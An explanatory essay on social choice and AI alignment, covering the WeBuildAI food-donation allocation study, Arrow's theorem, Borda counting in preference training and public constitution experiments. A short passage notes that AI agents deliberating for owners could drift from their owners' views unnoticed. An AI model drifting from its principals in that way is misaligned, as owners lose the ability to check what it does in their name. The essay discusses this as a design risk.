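The charity, 412 Food Rescue, collects surplus food from shops and caterers, and volunteers drive it to food pantries, shelters and similar organisations. Its staff chose the recipient of each donation by hand, and on a busy day one dispatcher might handle more than 100 donations. A fifth of the recipient organisations got 70 per cent of the donations. Sending food to the nearest recipient saves driving, but donors are often in wealthier areas, so the neediest recipients may get less. The staff were unsure how to balance reducing driving against serving the neediest.

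*WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) describes a year spent building an allocation program with the people involved. The 23 participants were three members of staff, eight employees of recipient organisations, six volunteers and six donors, with a couple who took part together counted as one.

Each participant compared 40 to 50 pairs of imaginary recipients and said which should get the donation. The recipients differed in up to eight ways, including the driving time from the donor, the poverty rate of the neighbourhood and the number of weeks since the last delivery. A program then fitted a score to each person's choices,

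μᵢ(x) = βᵢ · x,

where x lists a recipient's characteristics and βᵢ lists the weights that person i seemed to give them. Participants could also write their own scoring rules by hand. Fifteen completed every stage and chose between their two models. Ten kept the learned model and five kept the handwritten one.

The two methods sometimes brought out different values in the same person, so an objective can be unsettled even before two people disagree about it. One member of staff wrote rules that favoured poor neighbourhoods, but she gave more weight to driving time when choosing between pairs. She kept the learned model because she thought it reflected what mattered in practice. The director of a shelter kept his handwritten rules because he thought a policy should follow principles, even though they predicted only 76 per cent of his later choices and the learned model predicted 90 per cent.

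For each donation, every model ranks all the available recipients, and the program combines the rankings by the Borda rule. If there are m recipients, the first in a model's ranking gets m − 1 points, the second gets m − 2, and so on down to 0. The program shows the twelve recipients with the most points to a dispatcher, who makes the final choice.

The models' votes are not weighted equally. All but one of the participants who discussed the matter thought that influence should depend on a person's role. On average they gave 46 per cent of the votes to the charity's staff, 24 per cent to recipient organisations, 19 per cent to volunteers and 11 per cent to donors. Each staff member's model counts about five times as much as a recipient's. Nearly everyone, including the donors, ranked donors last or joint last. The researchers set these weights by averaging the participants' suggestions, but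 somebody had to choose that method before anyone could vote.

### Shorter drives and poorer neighbourhoods

The team tested the program on records of 1,760 donations from 2018. The results come from *WeBuildAI*.

| | Dispatchers | Voting models |
|---|---|---|
| Median distance driven | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |
| Median poverty rate where the food went | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Share of donations going to the less-served half of recipients | about 5% | about 20% |
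| Inequality between recipients (Gini index) | 68 | 42 |

The Gini index would be 0 if every organisation received the same number of donations and 100 if one received them all. Choosing recipients at random gave an index of 32.

The voting models did better than the dispatchers on both distance and equity. This is good for the charity, but it makes the experiment a weak test of voting, because a plan that improves on both aims needs no compromise between them. The dispatchers had not reached the Pareto frontier, partly because they tended to remember organisations they had served recently. A program built from one sensible person's weights might have achieved much of the same gain, but the researchers compared the vote only with the dispatchers and with random choice. Old records also cannot show whether a volunteer would have agreed to each new trip.

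The interviews are better evidence for the method. Every participant said that including several groups made the program seem fairer or more trustworthy. Staff had assumed that volunteers cared mainly about driving time, but some volunteers' models gave recipients' needs as much weight. Staff also found that they disagreed about whether to favour medium-sized or large organisations. One volunteer lost some trust in the charity when she saw how little weight its staff gave to poverty, but she still called the program fair because people had built it together. The procedure thus kept her support in a way that no set of weights could have. However, the participants had volunteered for a long project, and other people might have been less patient.

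The people who ate the food had no vote, because the charity had no contact details for them and they seldom knew where the food came from. Employees of the recipient organisations represented them instead. The researchers chose the eight characteristics, picking those that people had mentioned most often in earlier interviews and for which reliable data existed. The models' votes could not take anything else into account, just as Boston's timetable could not reflect a wish for stability that nobody had put into it.

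### Arrow's theorem

Social choice theory studies how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. Its central result, which the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1951, concerns rules that turn individual rankings into a collective one. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, set out what Arrow asked of such a rule:

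- It must work for any rankings that people might have.
- The collective ranking must be complete and transitive. It compares every pair of options, and if it puts X above Y and Y above Z, it also puts X above Z.
- If everyone prefers X to Y, so does the collective ranking.
- The collective ranking of X and Y depends only on how people rank those two. Arrow called this the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

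With three or more options, the only rules that meet all of these conditions are dictatorships, in which one person's strict preferences always prevail.

Majority voting on pairs of options fails the second condition. Suppose the council in the junction example adds a Plan D, which keeps Plan A's short walking time but turns one lane into a bus lane, and consults three people.

| | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
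|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | A | D | C |
| Bus passenger | D | C | A |
| Resident | C | A | D |

The driver would rather lose a lane than wait for a longer red light. The bus passenger has to cross the road to reach the stop, so a long walking time is her second choice. The resident also wants the long walking time, but the bus lane would take away a parking space. Each ranking makes sense, but two of the three people prefer A to D, two prefer D to C, and two prefer C to A. Whichever plan the council adopts, a majority would prefer one specific alternative.

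This gives a great deal of power to whoever arranges the votes, because the plan held back for the second vote always wins. If the chair puts A against D first, A wins and then loses to C. If the first vote is between D and C, D wins and then loses to A. If it is between C and A, C wins and then loses to D.

### What the Borda rule gives up

The Borda rule always produces a ranking, though sometimes with ties, and it has no dictator, but it violates independence. Lee and colleagues illustrate the rule with two voters, one who ranks three recipients a, b, c and one who ranks them b, c, a. Recipient b gets 3 points, a gets 2 and c gets 1, so b wins. But if c is closed that day, a and b tie, even though neither voter has changed their mind about a and b.

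Different voting rules can also produce different winners from the same ballots. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters and three options, here called X, Y and Z.

| Number of voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 4 | X, Y, Z |
| 4 | X, Z, Y |
| 9 | Y, Z, X |
| 4 | Z, X, Y |
| 2 | Z, Y, X |

Under the Borda rule, Z wins with 25 points to Y's 24 and X's 20. Under instant runoff, Z drops out because it has the fewest first choices, and X then beats Y by 12 to 11. A third method, ranked pairs, compares the options two at a time and drops the narrowest majority if the results form a cycle. Here that is X's one-vote lead over Y, so Y comes first. Arguing about the options would not help a council in this position, because its members would first have to agree on a voting rule, and they could easily work out which rule favoured their side.

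Voters can also gain by lying. If two of the nine people who put Y first pretended to rank Z last, Z would fall to 23 points and Y would win with 24. Lee and colleagues think this would be virtually impossible with their program, because each model votes on many donations that nobody can predict. That is reasonable for a single donation, but a small food pantry could exaggerate its preference for small organisations and gain a little from every vote. The effect would be slight when one recipient's model has 3 per cent of the votes, and the researchers say the question needs testing in practice.

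### Options that lie on one line

Arrow's first condition is that a rule must work for any set of rankings. In 1948 the economist Duncan Black found an important case in which majority voting works. The options must lie along a line, and each voter must have a single peak, a favourite point from which options get steadily worse in both directions. The favourite of the median voter, the person in the middle, then beats every other option by a majority, or at least ties if the number of voters is even.

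Walking time at the junction fits this description. Anyone who judges timings by the weighted total has a single peak, because the total falls as the walking time approaches that person's best figure and rises beyond it. If three people weight a pedestrian's second at 1, 1.5 and 2, their favourite walking times are about 13, 21 and 27 seconds. The second and third people would vote against any time shorter than 21 seconds, and the first and second against any longer one. The third person cannot raise the result by claiming to want 50 seconds, because 21 would still be in the middle.

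The bus lane removes this protection. When three options lie on a line and everyone's preferences have a single peak, nobody ranks the middle option last. But the driver ranks C last, the bus passenger A and the resident D, so none of the three plans can go in the middle. With a second issue, the council can no longer count on avoiding a cycle, though it still might if people's views on buses line up with their views on walking time, as political opinions often do.

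A vote without cycles may still be unfair. If all 900 vehicle occupants and 400 pedestrians voted, with every occupant using a weight of 1 and every pedestrian a weight of 2, the median voter would be in a vehicle. The walking time would be 13 seconds, the same as if no pedestrian had voted.

### Counting how much people care

Arrow's rankings do not record how strongly anyone feels. Suppose the three people at the junction score the plans from 0 to 10 instead.

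| | Plan A | Plan C | Plan D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| Bus passenger | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Resident | 2 | 10 | 0 |
| Total | 12 | 15 | **19** |

The rankings are the same as before, but the cycle has gone. Plan D wins because the driver barely minds it and the bus passenger badly wants it. This is an advantage over majority voting, which gives mild and strong preferences the same weight.

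The total, though, treats a point from the driver as equal to a point from the resident. If the resident's plans for the next ten years depend on the crossing, perhaps her points should count double. Plan C would then win with 25 points to Plan D's 19. We cannot tell from her scores whether they should count double, because she would give the same scores whether she felt everything mildly or intensely. Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that measuring how strongly people prefer each option does not avoid Arrow's result unless their scores can also be compared with one another.

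Comparing one person's feelings with another's requires a weight w, just as comparing seconds of their time did. Boston's modellers made that comparison for the parents when they rescaled the survey answers.

### Preference training as an election

Companies that build chatbots face the same problem on a much larger scale. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns from their choices how to score the chatbot's answers. The usual method assumes that a single score u lies behind everyone's choices, and that the chance of someone preferring answer a to answer b is

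e^u(a)/(e^u(a) + e^u(b)).

If a scores one point more than b, the formula predicts that about 73 per cent of choices will favour a. It treats the other 27 per cent as noise. But some of those choices may come from people who want something else, and the reward model has no information about who is answering.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved what happens when this method meets people who differ. The reward model ranks answers by their Borda count,

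BC(a) = (1/n) Σ_b p(a, b),

where n is the number of possible answers and p(a, b) is the share of people who prefer a to b. The reason is fairly simple. In the best fit, the predicted win rate of each answer, averaged over its rivals, matches the rate that the data show, so answers that win more often get higher scores. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn at random and a model flexible enough to fit any scores. Real training only approximates these conditions, but companies that use the method are still running something close to an election, usually without having chosen the voting rule.

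In the paper's example, a chatbot advises school pupils on going to college. Most users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, US government aid for students from low-income families, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. Suppose that 80 per cent of users lose 1 point each from reading about the grant, and the other 20 per cent gain 10. Users gain 1.2 points on average from the information, but in four comparisons out of five they prefer the answer without it.

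If the poorer users gained only 2 points, the average user would lose 0.4 points and the chatbot would be right to drop the subject. Yet everyone would make the same choices, so the training data would be identical. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons of this kind, even with unlimited data. Engineers who wanted the average would have to ask people how much each answer mattered, then decide how to compare different people's replies.

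Borda counting ranks answers by their average benefit when the differences between people look like random noise of the same kind for every answer. It may not do so when some answers matter enormously to a few people, because it tends to give their strong feelings less weight than an average would. This is sometimes helpful, since an average can let a small group with extreme views decide the result.

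Siththaranjan and colleagues' remedy is a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each answer, so that a wide range reveals disagreement. They tested it on a well-known set of comparisons in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. On jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer, an ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher 25 per cent of the time. The rate was 13 per cent for a model that predicted ranges, when answers were judged by the bottom of their range. This model was nearly as accurate on harmless requests, at 66 per cent compared with 68 for the ordinary model. But judging by the bottom of the range gives something close to a veto to whoever likes an answer least. That is wise when the answer explains how to make a weapon, though less obviously right when it gives information about a grant that most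 users find dull.

### Constitutions written by the public

People can also vote on principles. In constitutional AI, developers write a list of principles, called a constitution, and an AI model uses it to judge the answers of the model being trained. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, wrote its first constitution itself. In 2023 it worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, to let members of the public write one.

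*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which a sample of 1,002 American adults voted on short statements about how an AI should behave, and could add their own. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates and unsuitable statements, which left 275.

A program sorted the voters into two groups with similar opinions, then scored each statement by multiplying the share of each group that agreed with it. A statement with 95 per cent support in one group and 30 per cent in the other scores only 0.285, however large the first group is. The researchers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution. This put the cut-off at about 0.723, so a statement with 90 per cent support in one group and 80 per cent in the other,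 which scores 0.72, would have missed it.

About half of the ideas in the public constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public put more emphasis on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities. A model trained on the public version matched one trained on Anthropic's in language and mathematics, and showed less social bias in all nine categories tested. Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of whether either model obeyed its principles. *C3AI* (2025), a later study of how to write constitutions, noted that nobody had yet investigated how closely a model follows a given one.

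*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), which compares AI training with legal reasoning, cautions that the process involves a kind of majority rule. The multiplication answers part of that objection, because the smaller group could block a statement. But it protects only the groups the program finds. With two groups in a sample of 1,002, ten people who shared an unusual need could all agree and still have almost no effect on the result.

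A bigger limitation is that the scoring rule selects statements that nearly everyone already accepts, so the constitution leaves out most of what people disagree about. The participants agreed on a great deal, which is a useful discovery. But the researchers left the model to decide between popular principles when they conflict, as honesty and kindness often do. A constitution written this way for a junction would favour both safety and short waits without giving a value for w.

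OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that about 1,000 people in 19 countries each ranked four possible answers to between 5 and 20 prompts. An AI model ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. People agreed with the model about 80 per cent of the time. Disagreements were concentrated on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of conspiracy theories. The agreement is hard to interpret because developers had already trained the ranking model on human preferences and the Model Spec is open to different readings.

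OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposals and reviewed them internally. It adopted some, postponed others and rejected others for reasons of principle or feasibility. It did not ask the participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, concludes that companies have explored democratic methods but do not seem to have adopted them in a meaningful way. That is a little harsh, since this exercise did change the document, but OpenAI kept every decision for itself. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* lists collective alignment among the kinds of public feedback the company is still investing in.

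Governments that build their own models may have a stronger claim to speak for the public. *Living constitutions* (2026) proposes that citizens and a committee repeatedly draft, test and revise the constitution of a national model. In its tests, the constitution stayed stable even when half of the citizens were malicious, as long as three-quarters of the committee's seats went to people with good intentions. This suggests that the process can resist sabotage, but someone has to decide who fills those seats, and each side in a real dispute usually believes the other has bad intentions.

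*Habermolt* (2026) applies the idea behind the food charity's models to a public platform where AI agents deliberate for the people they represent. These agents could take part in far more decisions than their owners have time for. They could also drift from their owners' views, and owners without time to vote probably wouldn't have time to check for this drift.

### Who votes, on what, and who sets the agenda

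The three experiments with real participants differ less in how they count votes than in what happens before and after the count.

| | Who took part | What they judged | Who set the agenda | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food charity | 23 volunteers from four groups | Pairs of recipients | Researchers, after interviews | A dispatcher |
| Public constitution | 1,002 American adults who had heard of generative AI | Short statements | Researchers and participants | Researchers, by a scoring rule |
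| OpenAI | About 1,000 people who could read English | Answers to selected prompts | OpenAI | OpenAI |

The philosopher Iason Gabriel would judge these procedures by their fairness. According to Huang and colleagues, he thinks those who align AI with human values should look for principles that people widely regard as fair, rather than for the true moral theory. One way to find such principles is a process that gives nobody an arbitrary advantage. This is a good answer to the fear that engineers must solve ethics before they can build anything, and it fits the case of the volunteer who accepted a program she partly disliked. It would also forbid a chair from holding back a favourite plan until the last vote. But people can disagree about which procedure is fair. At the food charity, one participant did not think votes should depend on people's roles, and a fair process for settling that question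 would have needed its own voters.

Conitzer, Stuart Russell and their colleagues want developers to use social choice theory for these decisions. Developers could choose a representative sample of everyone whom a system affects, or let those people elect or appoint delegates. Others would have to speak for small children and animals. The theory cannot identify a perfect rule, but developers can use it to learn what they would sacrifice under each one. Choosing a rule with that knowledge is much better than adopting the Borda count by accident. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) surveys later proofs of where particular training methods fail.

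Researchers in this programme are less sure what people should vote on. Nobody could rank every possible setting of a neural network, so people usually compare a few answers, often ones the model has produced. Whoever picks those answers has some of the power of a chair who sets the agenda. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that a chatbot, unlike most elections, could use a voting rule with several winners and present a list of answers that represents different views. A signal controller can't do this because it has to pick one timing.

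Other critics think the search for a better rule misses the main problem. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, argues that the useful question is whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and what must be given up to achieve this. Developers, users and bystanders want different things and know different amounts about the system. LaCroix therefore treats alignment as a continuing task for institutions in which affected communities can contest the objectives and how others evaluate the results. On this view, somebody must remain accountable for the objectives even after a vote on them.

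This is the most convincing position for public decisions, and the experiments support it. OpenAI's participants could not appeal when the company rejected a proposal, and nobody in the public constitution experiment could vote to replace Anthropic as the decision-maker. A pedestrian who thinks the walking time is too short can at least complain to a councillor who wants to be re-elected. But many of the drivers at the junction may live elsewhere and have no vote in that election, so an accountable council can also neglect people.

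Arrow's theorem applies to institutions too. If the driver, the bus passenger and the resident sat on the council's transport committee, their votes would produce the same cycle, and the chair could still decide the winner by setting the order of the votes. But the chair would have to do so in a public meeting, and the losing side could object to the order and bring the plan back the following year.
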